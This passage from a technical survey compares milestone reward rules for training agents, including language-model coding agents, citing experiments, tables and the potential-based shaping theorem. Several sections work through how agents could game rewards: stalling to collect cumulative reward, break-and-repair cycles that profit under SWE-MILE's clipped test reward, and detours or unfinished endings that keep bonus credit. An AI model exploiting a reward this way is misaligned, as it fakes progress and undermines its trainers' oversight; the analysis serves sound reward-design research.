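The main test compares this reward with a cumulative reward, which gives the agent the whole current potential after every action. As in the light-bulb task, an agent can exploit the cumulative reward by waiting. Suppose a task has eight equal subgoals and lasts 20 steps. An agent that verifies seven subgoals on the first step and never answers earns 20 × 7/8 = 17.5. An agent that progresses steadily and completes the task on the last step earns only 10.5. If the reward is instead the change in potential,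 the first agent earns a total of 7/8 and the second earns 1.

Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each reward and with three other variants. They measured strict completion (the share of episodes in which every subgoal was verified) and the average share of subgoals verified, on one set of 500 episodes and a held-out set of 200.

| Training variant | Strict completion, 500 episodes | Subgoals verified, 500 episodes | Strict completion, 200 held-out episodes | Subgoals verified, 200 held-out episodes |
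|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative reward | 22.6% | 49.4% | 12.0% | 33.6% |
| No progress reward | 23.8% | 54.1% | 12.5% | 33.6% |
| Change in potential, no prerequisites | 25.2% | 51.7% | 14.5% | 35.0% |
| Change in potential, no prerequisites for the answer | 23.4% | 51.4% | 14.5% | 35.3% |
| Full method | 25.8% | 51.8% | 15.5% | 36.3% |

On the larger set, the full method completed 129 episodes, against 113 for the cumulative reward. The difference is 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 5.6 points. Part of this gap arises because the cumulative reward did worse than no progress reward at all. The full method beat no progress reward by 2.0 points.

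Even that comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the progress reward. In ViStep-RL, the agent earns its reward for a correct answer through the potential, so removing the progress term also removes that reward and leaves only the penalties for errors. The model trained this way still verified the largest share of subgoals on the 500 episodes, although it completed fewer tasks and no longer ranked first on subgoals in the held-out set.

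The prerequisite rule contributed little on its own. Removing it everywhere lowered performance on the larger set by 0.6 points, or three episodes. Removing it only for the final answer lowered performance by 2.4 points. It is odd that the smaller change had the larger effect, which suggests that some of these differences are noise.

None of the five variants uses a first-achievement bonus. Such a bonus would also give the agent nothing for holding evidence it already has, so it would remove the incentive to wait. The 3.2-point gain counts against rewarding the agent at every step, but it doesn't show whether the agent should lose credit when evidence becomes invalid.

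A separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model compared the progress reward with a reward for the final answer alone, assigning credit action by action in both cases. Strict completion on 200 episodes was 60.0% with the progress reward and 53.5% with the final-answer reward. This again supports partial credit, but the experiment did not compare paying for milestones once with paying by current state.

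### Learning a score that can fall

A robot that relies on cameras has no direct measure of its progress. A common solution is to train a model to estimate progress from videos of successful demonstrations, using elapsed time as the label. A frame halfway through the video gets 0.5, and the last frame gets 1. Because these labels only rise, the model may keep predicting progress after the robot drops what it was carrying, so the robot earns a reward for the action that caused the drop.

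*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan et al., 2026) adds examples of lost progress to the training data. When a cup slips from a robot's gripper, progress has clearly fallen, but it is hard to say exactly how much remains. Annotators therefore mark events in recordings of real robots and leave the numerical score to the model. The events are stalls, losses that are later recovered, permanent losses, and failed attempts that make no further progress.

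For a loss followed by a recovery, training penalizes any score during the loss that isn't clearly lower than the scores before and after it:

penalty = max(0, p − min(p_before, p_after) + m)²

Here p is the predicted progress during the loss and m is the required margin. Suppose the model predicts 0.6 before the drop and 0.7 after the recovery, and the margin is 0.1. The penalty is 0.15², or 0.0225, if the model predicts 0.65 while the cup is on the table, and zero if it predicts 0.5 or lower. Ordinary successful demonstrations still use time labels, which keep the scores spread between 0 and 1.

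The robot's reward is the task's own reward plus γp(t+1) − p(t), with the terminal potential set to zero. With γ = 0.99, the added term is −0.503 when the robot drops from 0.8 to 0.3 and +0.492 when it climbs back to 0.8 on the next step. After discounting, the two terms total −0.016. The robot would have received the same small penalty for delay by standing still at 0.8 for both steps, so dropping and recovering earns it nothing extra.

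The clearest evidence for this approach comes from Nie and colleagues' comparison on four simulated tasks, which varied only the training of the progress model. Average success over the course of the robot's training was 19.6% with time labels alone, 36.7% with time labels and marked events, and 19.4% with time labels and judgments about which of two whole attempts was better. The same reward rule therefore worked much better with a score trained to recognize lost and stalled progress.

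The full system also did well against other rewards. Across 40 simulated tasks in LIBERO, a benchmark for robot manipulation, success was on average 18.16 percentage points higher than with the task's own reward alone. On real robots, 30 minutes of training produced these success rates:

| Reward | Three insertion tasks | Three other manipulation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task's own reward only | 23.3% | 66.7% |
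| Robometer, another learned reward model | 37.8% | 81.7% |
| Event2Reward | 60.0% | 90.0% |

These experiments test the quality of the progress score, but not what would happen if the robot were rewarded only the first time it reached each level of progress.

### When the score misses the damage

The current-state rule needs a check that detects when a milestone is reached and when it has been undone, whatever the agent has done to the state since reaching it. A first-achievement bonus only needs a check that detects each milestone once. If the current-state check misses a loss, the agent keeps credit for a milestone it has undone.

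This problem is manageable when the designer controls the environment. Hu and colleagues accept a task into their collection only if its score falls when completed work is damaged. They also try 14 ways of cheating, such as submitting empty output or copying the input files, and require all of them to score zero. However, someone must write and test a new generator for each kind of task, and the resulting tasks are synthetic.

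The objection is much stronger for scores learned from images. Nie and colleagues tested the progress models from their four-task comparison on 46 recordings in which a robot lost progress and never recovered it. The model trained with marked events satisfied only 54.47% of the required comparisons, against 41.62% for the model trained on time labels alone. Robots still learned faster with the better of these scores, so an unreliable score can be useful. But the rule will often fail to penalize a loss, even if the designer adopted it for that purpose.

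Chen and colleagues calculate how much checking errors can distort the reward. If the first reading is exact and every later potential is off by at most ε, the total reward for an undiscounted episode is off by at most ε, however long the episode lasts. A cumulative reward over T steps could be off by as much as Tε.

Errors in a check affect the credit for individual steps more. Suppose a check wrongly reports that a passing test has failed, then gives the correct result one step later. Under ViStep-RL's immediate credit, the first action appears to have broken the test and the second appears to have fixed it. Under TEV's method, only the second action gets the wrong credit, because each turn's total depends on the potential just before that turn and at the end.

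### How much checking each rule needs

Rewarding every step by the change in state requires checking the state after every step, which adds little time when the check is quick. Grading a finished TEV attempt takes a median of 0.3 seconds. If the progress score takes about as long, checking after each of 41 tool calls, the median number in one of Hu and colleagues' tests, adds about 12 seconds to an attempt that typically lasts 12.4 minutes. In the 9B experiment, training with the progress score used less computing time per step than training without it. Nie and colleagues included the time spent computing rewards in their 30-minute limit.

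Checking the state after every step is harder when the test suite is slow. If the tests take 10 minutes, running them after each of 50 steps takes more than eight hours. Running tests in parallel, as the coding method SWE-MILE does, shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. The designer can also check less often. Because potential differences telescope, checking every tenth step gives the same undiscounted total as checking every step. The agent then learns only which block of ten steps caused a change, not which step within it.

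The advantage moves to the current-state rule when training gives a single score to the whole attempt. Without discounting, that score depends only on the first and last states. The first-achievement bonus depends on everything in between, because a test may have passed at step 20 and failed again by step 30. Take an attempt of 50 steps and one milestone that first holds after step 20:

| How training assigns credit | Checks under the current-state rule | Checks under the first-achievement bonus |
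|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole attempt | 2 | 21 |
| A separate reward for each step | 51 | 21 |

The counts include a check of the starting state. The first-achievement bonus needs no more checks once the milestone is in the record, so it needs fewer checks than the current-state rule for step-by-step credit. If the agent never reaches the milestone, however, the bonus needs all 51 checks in both rows. The bonus takes little computation only where the environment already reports each milestone as it happens, as Crafter does. If the test suite takes ten minutes and each attempt gets one score, the current-state rule needs 20 minutes of testing, and the first-achievement bonus needs between three and a half and eight and a half hours.

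## Using one rule for some milestones and the other for the rest

A designer can choose a rule for each milestone instead of one rule for the whole task. For example, the designer can reward a coding agent once for reading a file, since the text stays in its transcript, and reward it for a test based on the test's current status, since a test that passed earlier may be failing now.

Let K be the milestones that the agent keeps credit for, and C the milestones it can lose credit for. The reward at each step is then the change in

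Mixed(t) = Σ w_i h_i(t) for milestones in K + Σ w_i b_i(s_t) for milestones in C

These rewards telescope too, so the undiscounted total is Mixed(T) − Mixed(0). A milestone that the agent can't lose can go in either set, because both rules then give the same reward. If the agent can lose it, the designer has to decide whether the loss matters. Tests go in C because a broken test spoils a repair, while wood goes in K because wood used to make a table has served its purpose.

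### Files read and tests passing

The clearest example is the reward that *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses to train language-model agents on two types of software task. In one, called issue resolution, the agent fixes a reported bug. In the other, it writes a whole package from a specification.

For bug fixing, each task has a list of relevant files, taken from the dataset's annotations or from the files that a reference solution changes. Each file's score starts at 0, rises to 0.2 when the file's path appears in search results, and rises to 1.0 when the agent sees the contents. The score never falls, and the file potential is the average score over all relevant files. This amounts to a first-achievement bonus with two levels for each file. A failed attempt to open a file earns nothing, because the score depends on what the agent saw.

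If the score instead followed what was on display at each step, opening a second file would cancel the credit for the first. Keeping the maximum avoids this and ensures that rereading a file adds no credit. But the score also stays at 1.0 after the agent edits a file, even though the text it read earlier may be out of date.

Tests follow the current-state rule. Let p be the share of target tests now fixed, meaning tests that failed at the start and should pass after the repair. Let b be the share of initially passing tests that now fail. The test potential is

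p − 0.1 (if any initially passing test now fails) − 0.5 × b

The total potential is 0.05 times the file potential plus 0.2 times the test potential, and the reward for each step is the change in this total. The table below shows a made-up task with two relevant files, four target tests and 100 tests that pass at the start.

| Step | File potential | Test potential | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search shows both file paths | 0.2 | 0 | +0.010 |
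| Reads one file | 0.6 | 0 | +0.020 |
| Reads it again | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit fixes two target tests and breaks ten others | 0.6 | 0.35 | +0.070 |
| Edit repairs nine of the ten | 0.6 | 0.395 | +0.009 |
| Edit repairs the last one | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.021 |

Repairing the last broken test earns more than repairing the nine before it, because the fixed deduction of 0.1 applies while any test is broken. Cui and colleagues added this deduction because one broken test would hardly change the share b, since a project usually has 10 to 100 times as many passing tests as target tests.

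However, each broken test after the first lowers the reward by only 0.001 in this example. An edit that fixes one target test earns a positive reward even if it breaks 29 others. The final reward has to discourage such edits, since it requires every test to pass.

### Gains from each half of the reward

Cui and colleagues keep a second copy of the project so that they can score the tests after every edit without making the agent wait. Software repeats each edit in the copy and runs the tests there while the agent keeps working. In bug fixing, a test run took 7.3 seconds on average, but waiting for the last results added only about 2 seconds to an attempt.

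Writing whole packages needs far more testing. A test run took 309 seconds and each attempt had about 27 of them, which adds up to about 2.3 hours of testing for 29 minutes of work by the agent. Even with four copies running in parallel, only about 35% of attempts had all their tests finished by the time the agent was done. The remaining tests ran while other attempts were still in progress.

Cui and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to fix bugs and tested it on two sets of real software issues, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They averaged its success rates over four attempts per task.

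| Training reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Turns per attempt on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.6% | 30.8% | 79.6 |
| Final result only, with GRPO | 58.2% | 33.9% | 113.5 |
| SWE-MILE without milestone rewards | 59.4% | 34.7% | 115.5 |
| SWE-MILE with files only | 60.7% | 35.8% | 96.4 |
| SWE-MILE with tests only | 62.0% | 38.0% | 87.3 |
| SWE-MILE with both | 63.8% | 39.3% | 81.8 |

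On Verified, rewarding files alone added 1.3 percentage points, rewarding tests alone added 2.6, and rewarding both added 4.4. The two rewards therefore seem to give the agent different information. The best competing method, which uses a language model to grade attempts, reached 60.5% on Verified and 36.6% on Pro. For every method, Cui and colleagues evaluated a checkpoint every five training steps and reported the best one, so differences of a point or two deserve some caution.

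The experiment removed each reward in turn but never switched a reward to the other rule. No version gave one-time credit for each passing test, so the results can't show whether taking credit back for broken tests helped.

Success rose and then fell as the weights increased, and too much weight on tests did more harm than too much weight on files. Cui and colleagues suggest that strong milestone rewards may suppress exploration.

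### How clipping makes a cycle profitable

For whole packages, SWE-MILE drops the file potential and counts passing tests. A single edit can change the result of hundreds of tests, so Cui and colleagues limit how much one step can earn or lose:

reward = 0.1 × (change in the number of passing tests, limited to between −6 and +3)

The lower limit is further from zero to keep a stronger penalty for breaking tests. But the limits also stop the rewards from telescoping. The following figures are calculated from the published formula, before the weight of 0.1 is applied, and are not reported results.

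| Cycle | Breaking | Repairing | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks 3 tests, repairs them in one edit | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| Breaks 12 tests, repairs them in one edit | −6 | +3 | −3 |
| Breaks 12 tests, repairs them three at a time | −6 | +12 | +6 |
| Breaks 300 tests, repairs them three at a time | −6 | +300 | +294 |

Every row would total zero without the limits. Under the limits, an agent that breaks everything with a typo and fixes it in the next edit loses 3 points, while one that causes the same damage and repairs it gradually gains points. The limits also reward real progress unevenly. An edit that makes 30 new tests pass earns 3 points, but ten edits that each make three new tests pass earn 30 in total.

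Cui and colleagues say that paying by potential differences prevents agents from gaining by breaking and repairing code. That is true of their bug-fixing reward, which has no limits, but not of their whole-package reward. They report no such cycles in the whole-package experiments, and they don't test training without the limits. An agent that had learned to repeat repairs would probably take more turns, but on NL2Repo-Bench, one of the two whole-package benchmarks, their agent took 90 turns per attempt and scored 33.1, while one trained with GRPO took 124 turns and scored 28.0.

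Two other features of SWE-MILE make the cycle harder to learn. The software usually tests consecutive edits to exactly the same files together, and it shares the net change equally among them. Breaking and then repairing code in one file may therefore earn nothing, although a small edit to another file in between would cause the break and the repair to be tested separately.

SWE-MILE also rewards each action mainly for its own effect. An action that breaks six or more tests receives −0.6 after weighting, and the share of later rewards that SWE-MILE passes back to it can't exceed 0.54. The milestone reward therefore discourages the damaging action however many repairs follow. The same limits would be riskier in a method such as TEV, which credits each action with all the reward that follows it. If one action broke 12 tests and later actions repaired them three at a time, the damaging action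 would receive −0.6 + 1.2 = +0.6 before any comparison with other attempts.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends that designers either use exact potential differences or explain why they need something else. Here a designer can use exact differences and still shrink large jumps by changing the potential, for instance to the square root of the number of passing tests. Going from 0 to 100 passing tests then earns 10 points whether it takes one edit or fifty, and breaking and repairing tests always earns a net reward of zero.

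### Comparing each program with the best so far

Both rules can also influence the reward for a single measure. In *COBALT* (2026), a language model writes a series of programs for the same problem. Part of the reward for each new program is

0.1 × (its test pass rate − the best earlier pass rate)

Under COBALT's rule, a program that beats the record earns the improvement, as under a best-total-so-far reward, but a program that falls short loses points. Suppose five successive programs pass 40%, 80%, 50%, 50% and 80% of the tests. The rewards for the last four are +0.04, −0.03, −0.03 and 0. Rewarding the change from one program to the next would instead give +0.04, −0.03, 0 and +0.03. COBALT's rule penalizes every program below the record and gives no reward for getting back to it.

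COBALT trains on one turn at a time, with the earlier programs taken from stored attempts, so these amounts don't add up to a return for a whole episode. Among the programs possible at a given turn, the rule favours one that keeps what the best earlier program achieved.

### Height on a ladder and distance to a crate

In their light-bulb benchmark, Bushuyeu and colleagues reward changes in current distances in the full task, but new maximum height in the separate climbing task. They use maximum height so that climbing the same section again earns nothing. They also see no need to take back the height reward after a fall, because a fall already has its own penalty and ends the episode. That penalty is fairly small, though. A metre of new height has a weight of 500 and a fall has a weight of 200, so a fall cancels only 40 centimetres of climbing. Success requires a gain of about a metre, so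 a robot that falls from just below that height keeps about 60% of its climbing reward, leaving aside smaller terms.

For carrying the bulb, Bushuyeu and colleagues reject the record because a robot could drop the bulb just short of the crate and keep nearly all the credit. But their distance rule doesn't solve this problem by itself. If the old bulb starts 4 metres from the crate and the robot drops it 40 centimetres away, the robot has earned 9 of the 10 points for disposal progress. It keeps those points under either rule if the bulb stays where it fell. Under the distance rule, the robot loses points only if the bulb rolls away from the crate or the robot carries it away.

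Other parts of the reward discourage dropping the bulb. A drop incurs a penalty and ends the episode, so the robot also misses 5 points for disposal and 10 for completing the whole task. The current-state rule takes away a milestone's points only for losses that the milestone's score can detect. To make the robot lose the 9 points when it drops the bulb, the designer could count the distance only while the robot is holding the bulb or once the bulb is in the crate.

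The full task also combines the two rules. Up to 30 of its 55 points come from current distances, and the other 25 are bonuses that the robot receives once and keeps. A robot that puts the ladder in place earns up to 5 points for the distance and 2 for completion. If it then knocks the ladder away, it can lose the 5 but keeps the 2.

Bushuyeu and colleagues tested GR00T N1.7, a pretrained robot-control model from NVIDIA, without further training. Their evaluation score gives partial credit for an attempt's best moment. GR00T scored 0.088 on average, compared with 0.086 for a policy that commands no action and 0.057 for random actions. None of the three completed any of the 12 subtasks, so their scores are all partial credit.

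On the subtask of putting the old bulb in the crate, random actions scored 0.33 and GR00T scored 0. A score of 0.33 means the robot met two-thirds of the conditions that did not already hold at the start. One condition is that the hand has let go of the bulb, so the random policy may have earned part of its score by dropping it. We can learn little about training from these results, because Bushuyeu and colleagues trained no policy on either reward.

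### Paying only when there is no way back

An earlier approach, from *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024), sorts milestones by whether the agent can lose them. It describes a task as an automaton, a finite-state machine like the reward machine for the key, and gives each state a distance to completion. When the agent moves from one state to another, it earns the reduction in distance, but only if no path in the automaton leads back to the earlier state. The agent earns nothing for progress it could undo, so it can't collect reward by repeatedly losing and regaining the same milestone.

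The rule works well when progress is permanent, but it would give a coding agent no guidance if the automaton tracked which tests currently pass. Any test can break again, so every improvement short of completion would have a path back. The designer could make the automaton record which tests have ever passed, but that would bring back the first-achievement bonus, which doesn't account for later losses.

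Permanent milestones don't guarantee a good policy either. Kwon and colleagues give an example in which an agent has 25 steps to collect a blue flag and an orange flag. Each flag earns 1 point and the discount factor is 0.9. One policy collects the blue flag at step 10 and then can't reach the orange flag in time. Another collects the orange flag at step 16 and the blue flag at step 20:

Blue flag only: 0.9^9 ≈ 0.39

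Both flags: 0.9^15 + 0.9^19 ≈ 0.34

The policy that makes less progress earns more, because its only reward comes sooner. No progress is lost in this example, so taking back credit for lost progress wouldn't help. As Wang and colleagues note, even a one-time bonus can change which attempts score best.

Kwon and colleagues propose raising the reward for the steps the agent isn't reaching. After a set number of episodes, if too few have succeeded, they increase the distances for all states at or before the furthest point the current best policy reaches. In the example, collecting the second flag then earns 101 points instead of 1, and the policy that collects both flags earns 13.85 while the other still earns 0.39. A much smaller increase would have been enough here, since any reward above about 1.34 for the second flag reverses the ranking.

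In experiments on simulated grid worlds, a continuous ball-touching task and a running robot, agents generally learned faster with these adaptive rewards than with the alternatives. The exception was an office task in which the agent's movements were unreliable. Kwon and colleagues think the agent may have learned to use a nearby coffee machine that left it with a longer route to the mail and the office. A simple reward of 1 point for every reduction in distance, with no check for a path back, usually did worst. But it also lacked the adaptive distances, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of withholding rewards for reversible progress.

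### When the agent needs a lost milestone again

Whether a loss matters can change during an episode. An agent needs a key until it has opened the door, and can then drop the key without harm. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) gives a precise rule for such cases. LAMA is a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. It uses landmarks, which are conditions that must hold at some point in every successful plan.

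LAMA keeps a record of the landmarks reached so far. A landmark in the record counts as required again if it no longer holds and either of these is true:

- It is part of the goal.
- It must hold directly before another landmark that is not yet in the record.

LAMA then estimates how much work is left by adding the number of landmarks not yet reached to the number required again. It uses this estimate to guide its search, but a designer could also reward an agent for each reduction in it. The table applies this idea to a task with three landmarks: holding the key, opening the door and reaching the goal.

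| Step | Landmarks left | Reward for reducing them | First-achievement bonus | Current-state rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the key | 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Drops it | 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Picks it up again | 2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Opens the door | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Drops the key | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Reaches the goal | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The reward based on LAMA's count penalizes the agent for dropping the key before opening the door, but not afterwards. It also rewards the agent for picking the key up again while the key is still useful, which the first-achievement bonus doesn't do.

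The rule can still miss a loss that matters. Suppose the door must be open at the end, but it locks again after the agent has dropped the key. LAMA counts the door as required again, but not the key, because the only landmark that needs the key is already in the record. The agent would earn nothing for going back for the key. A designer also needs to know which milestones depend on which. LAMA derives these dependencies from a formal description of every action, and even then it can only approximate the full list of landmarks. For most software projects, someone would have to write the dependencies by hand.

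Some tasks require the same milestone several times even when nothing goes wrong. For example, an agent delivering three packages must pick up and drop off each one. If only the first pick-up earns a bonus, the other two go unrewarded, but if every pick-up earns one, the agent can collect points by repeatedly lifting and dropping the same package. *Revisiting Landmarks* (2025), which is also about planning, handles repeated milestones by letting the agent repeat a sequence of landmarks only if it has delivered more packages than it had the last time. The number of packages still to deliver at the start sets the maximum number of repeats. A reward based on this rule would cover all three deliveries but give nothing for taking a delivered package away and bringing it back.

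## Whether either rule changes which policy is best

Designers add milestone rewards to help an agent learn, but they judge it on the task itself, so the policy that earns the most reward in training may not be the one that does the task best. A theorem from 1999 gives conditions under which this can't happen. Either rule can meet these conditions, but only with corrections for discounting and for the end of the episode, which designers often leave out.

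### The invariance theorem

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that adding a potential difference to the reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, explains their result in a set of lecture slides. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and add

F(t) = γΦ(t+1) − Φ(t)

to the task's own reward at every step. Every policy that is optimal with the added reward is then also optimal without it, and the reverse. This holds for any Φ. A badly chosen potential can slow learning, but it can't make a worse policy the best one.

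The proof uses telescoping. Suppose the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. After T steps, the added rewards have a discounted sum of γ^TΦ(T) − Φ(0), and the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. If U is the discounted sum of the task's own rewards, the return is therefore

U − Φ(0)

The agent's actions can't affect Φ(0), because the starting state comes before them. Every policy's return therefore falls by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The gaps between their returns don't change either, so a policy that is nearly optimal in training is nearly optimal in the task.

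The same argument applies at each later decision. When the agent chooses an action in state s, the potential of s is already fixed, so the long-run value of every available action falls by the same amount, Φ(s), and the best action doesn't change.

Klassen's slides give a numerical example based on a simplified version of the circling bicycle. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching the goal, with no discounting. If the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. The agent can then gain 1 point each time it goes forward and back, so it never needs to reach the goal. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 4. Going forward and back then loses 2 points, as it did in the original task.

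A reward that leaves the best policy unchanged can still help the agent find it sooner. Some methods, such as Q-learning, keep updating an estimate of each action's long-run value. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for such methods, adding potential differences to the reward leads to the same updates as building the potential into the initial estimates. A milestone potential therefore has the agent start by assuming that states with more milestones are better, then correct that assumption through experience. The ideal potential would be the best return the agent can achieve from each state, but a designer who knew those returns would have little need to train the agent.

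### Potentials that depend on the past

The current-state rule fits the theorem directly because its potential depends only on the state. The first-achievement bonus also fits if the state includes the milestone record. One of the 1999 experiments did this for an agent that had to collect numbered flags on a grid in the right order. The researchers made the list of flags collected so far part of the state and used the number collected in the potential.

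*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021) gives the argument for a potential that depends on the whole history of visited states, h, by replacing Φ(s) with Φ(h). The terms cancel as before, and the value of every action the agent could take next falls by the same amount, Φ(h). Because the terms cancel within each episode, this holds whether or not the agent can see the record, but a critic that can't see it will still make poor predictions.

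Their own potential is a milestone record with equal weights:

Φ(h) = η × c(h)

Here c(h) is the number of subgoals the agent has reached so far, in the required order, and η sets how much each is worth.

Okudo and Yamada asked people without expertise in the tasks to name subgoals, then tested the potential on three simulated tasks: walking through four connected rooms, steering a ball past obstacles, and moving a box with a robot arm. They compared it with no added reward, with the same potential using random subgoals, and with a "naive" potential that equals η while the agent is at a subgoal and 0 everywhere else.

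| Average result | Human subgoals | Random subgoals | No added reward | Naive potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms: episodes until the agent finishes in 50 steps | 35.9 | 37.7 | 53.9 | 376 |
| Ball: episodes until the agent finishes in 1,000 steps | 63.7 | 72.4 | 101 | 92.0 |
| Robot arm: training epochs until 60% success | 75.1 | 175 | 110 | 189 |
| Robot arm: final success rate | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

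Human subgoals gave the fastest learning in all three tasks, but their advantage over no added reward was statistically significant only for the ball, not for the four rooms or the robot arm. Random subgoals did almost as well as human ones in the four rooms, where about 65% of randomly chosen states lie on a best route. For the robot arm, where none do, random subgoals did worse than no added reward.

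The naive potential is a current-state potential. In the four rooms, its best policy is essentially the same as that of the other methods, yet at the end of training the agent still needed 552 steps per episode on average, compared with 19.1 with human subgoals. The theorem therefore guarantees little about how well an agent learns. People often chose doorways as subgoals, and the agent has to leave a doorway to make progress. Under the naive potential, it loses the credit when it leaves, whether it continues towards the goal or turns back. Under the record, it keeps the credit in both cases, and its next gain comes from moving further towards the goal. Not all current-state potentials have this problem. One based on the distance left to walk, for example, would keep rising as the agent moved beyond the doorway towards the goal.

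### Taking the credit back when the episode ends

The proof above assumed that the task never ends. Most milestone tasks do end, and then one more term remains. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works out the return for an episode of T steps:

U + γ^TΦ(T) − Φ(0)

The starting potential is still harmless, but the agent's actions determine where the episode ends, so they also determine Φ(T). Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. One earns 100 points from the task and has a potential of 10, while the other earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. If the agent is one step away from both, in a state with a potential of 0, their returns are

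100 + 10γ and 1,000γ

For any γ above about 0.10, the agent does better by choosing the worthless ending. The equivalent in a milestone task is an agent that learns to finish with many milestones in place but the task unfinished.

Setting the terminal potential to zero fixes this. The final payment is then 0 − Φ(T−1), which takes back all the credit the agent still has. The potential must be zero at every ending, including when the agent runs out of time. A state where one episode ends can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Leaving out the final payment doesn't work, because the potential of the second-to-last state then remains in the sum and can change the best policy in the same way.

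If the terminal potential is zero, both rules add the same total to every episode that starts in the same state. The table shows an undiscounted episode in which the agent starts with no milestones and each milestone is worth 1.

| Step | First-achievement bonus | Current-state rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gains A | +1 | +1 |
| Gains B | +1 | +1 |
| Loses A | 0 | −1 |
| Episode ends | −2 | −1 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

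Losing A doesn't change the total, because an agent that kept A would have the point deducted at the end anyway. The current-state rule deducts the point when the agent loses A, and the first-achievement bonus deducts it at the end. So with this correction, the rules differ only in the timing of rewards, which can affect how quickly an agent learns but not which policy is best.

The one exception to the need for zero is when there is no discounting and every possible ending has the same potential, whatever its value. Endings would have the same potential if every attempt finished with the same milestones, but failed attempts usually finish with fewer than successful ones.

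Okudo and Yamada's published algorithm has no step that sets the terminal potential to zero. This matters very little in the four rooms. With η = 0.01 and two subgoals, an agent can keep at most 0.02 at the end, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. At their discount factor of 0.99, that is enough to make a route through both subgoals worthwhile if it is one step longer than the shortest route, but not if it is two steps longer.

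### A plain bonus under discounting

A designer who writes "give 1 point for the key" usually means a single payment of 1, with nothing to follow. When γ is below 1, this is not the potential difference in the theorem. Suppose the potential rises from 0 to 1 when the agent picks up the key, and γ = 0.99. The agent should then receive

- 0.99 when it picks up the key, because γ × 1 − 0 = 0.99
- −0.01 at each later step, because γ × 1 − 1 = −0.01
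- −1 at the last step, because 0 − 1 = −1

These rewards have a discounted sum of zero. They work like a loan at 1% interest per step, where the agent gets the credit early, is charged interest for each step it keeps it, and repays it at the end. The agent never repays a plain bonus of the same size, so the bonus increases its total discounted reward.

The gift can change which route is best. Suppose a goal is worth 1 and a direct route reaches it in 10 steps. A detour takes 20 steps but passes a milestone at step 5, for which the designer pays a bonus of 0.5. The returns are

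Direct route: 0.99^10 ≈ 0.904

Detour: 0.99^20 + 0.5 × 0.99^5 ≈ 0.818 + 0.476 ≈ 1.29

The bonus makes the detour the better policy, even though it takes twice as long to do the same task. Any bonus above about 0.09 would be enough. With a bonus of 0.5, a detour of up to 84 steps would be the better policy.

The next table shows how each correction affects the detour's return. The direct route's return is 0.904 in every row because it never reaches the milestone.

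| Reward for the milestone | Return from the detour | Better route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | Direct |
| Plain bonus | 1.293 | Detour |
| Discounted potential difference, credit kept at the end | 1.223 | Detour |
| Plain bonus, taken back at the end | 0.884 | Direct |
| Discounted potential difference, terminal potential zero | 0.818 | Direct |

Most of the distortion comes from credit that the agent keeps at the end. Taking back the plain bonus restores the right choice here, but only because the bonus is small. With a bonus of 1, the detour would return 0.951 even after the bonus is taken back, which would again make it the best policy. Only the rule in the last row gives the detour exactly its return in the task.

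The plain current-state rule has the same flaw, as a little algebra shows:

Φ(t+1) − Φ(t) = [γΦ(t+1) − Φ(t)] + (1 − γ)Φ(t+1)

The part in brackets is the potential difference from the theorem. The rest is a small reward at every step, equal to 1% of the potential when γ = 0.99. Using a plain difference is therefore a weak version of the mistake of rewarding the agent at every step while a milestone holds. If the agent on the detour loses the milestone at step 15, the plain current-state rule subtracts 0.5 × 0.99^15, or about 0.430. The detour then earns 0.863, which is less than the direct route earns but still more than the detour is worth.

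An added reward can leave the best policies unchanged even if it isn't a potential difference. If there is no discounting and every attempt has to pass through the same door, a bonus for the door adds the same amount to every return. Ng, Harada and Russell proved a partial converse, that only potential differences preserve the best policies, but the course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the proof needs an assumption about how the environment can move between states. For a particular task, Grześ shows that other rewards are safe too, for instance when the expected added reward is the same for every action in every state. A designer has to know the environment's transition probabilities to check this, while a potential difference needs no such check.

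### Credit that the agent keeps on purpose

Some designers deliberately omit the terminal correction. In TEV, an attempt earns 1 point for passing plus 0.25 times its final potential. Hu and colleagues keep the final potential so that the agent can still learn from groups of attempts that all fail.

One argument is that little can go wrong, because any attempt that passes earns 1.25, more than any attempt that fails. If each policy always produces the same outcome, the best policy for the combined reward also passes.

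Policies with uncertain outcomes need separate treatment, because training compares their average rewards. Suppose one policy passes 10% of the time and leaves the task almost complete when it fails, with a potential close to 1. Another passes 25% of the time but ends with no progress when it fails.

First policy: 0.10 × 1.25 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.35

Second policy: 0.25 × 1.25 + 0.75 × 0 ≈ 0.31

Training favours the policy that succeeds less often. Hu and colleagues work out how far this can go. Let λ be the weight on the potential, and let p₁ and p₂ be the pass rates of the less and the more successful policy. The combined reward can prefer the less successful one only if

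p₂ − p₁ < λ(1 − p₁) / (1 + λ)

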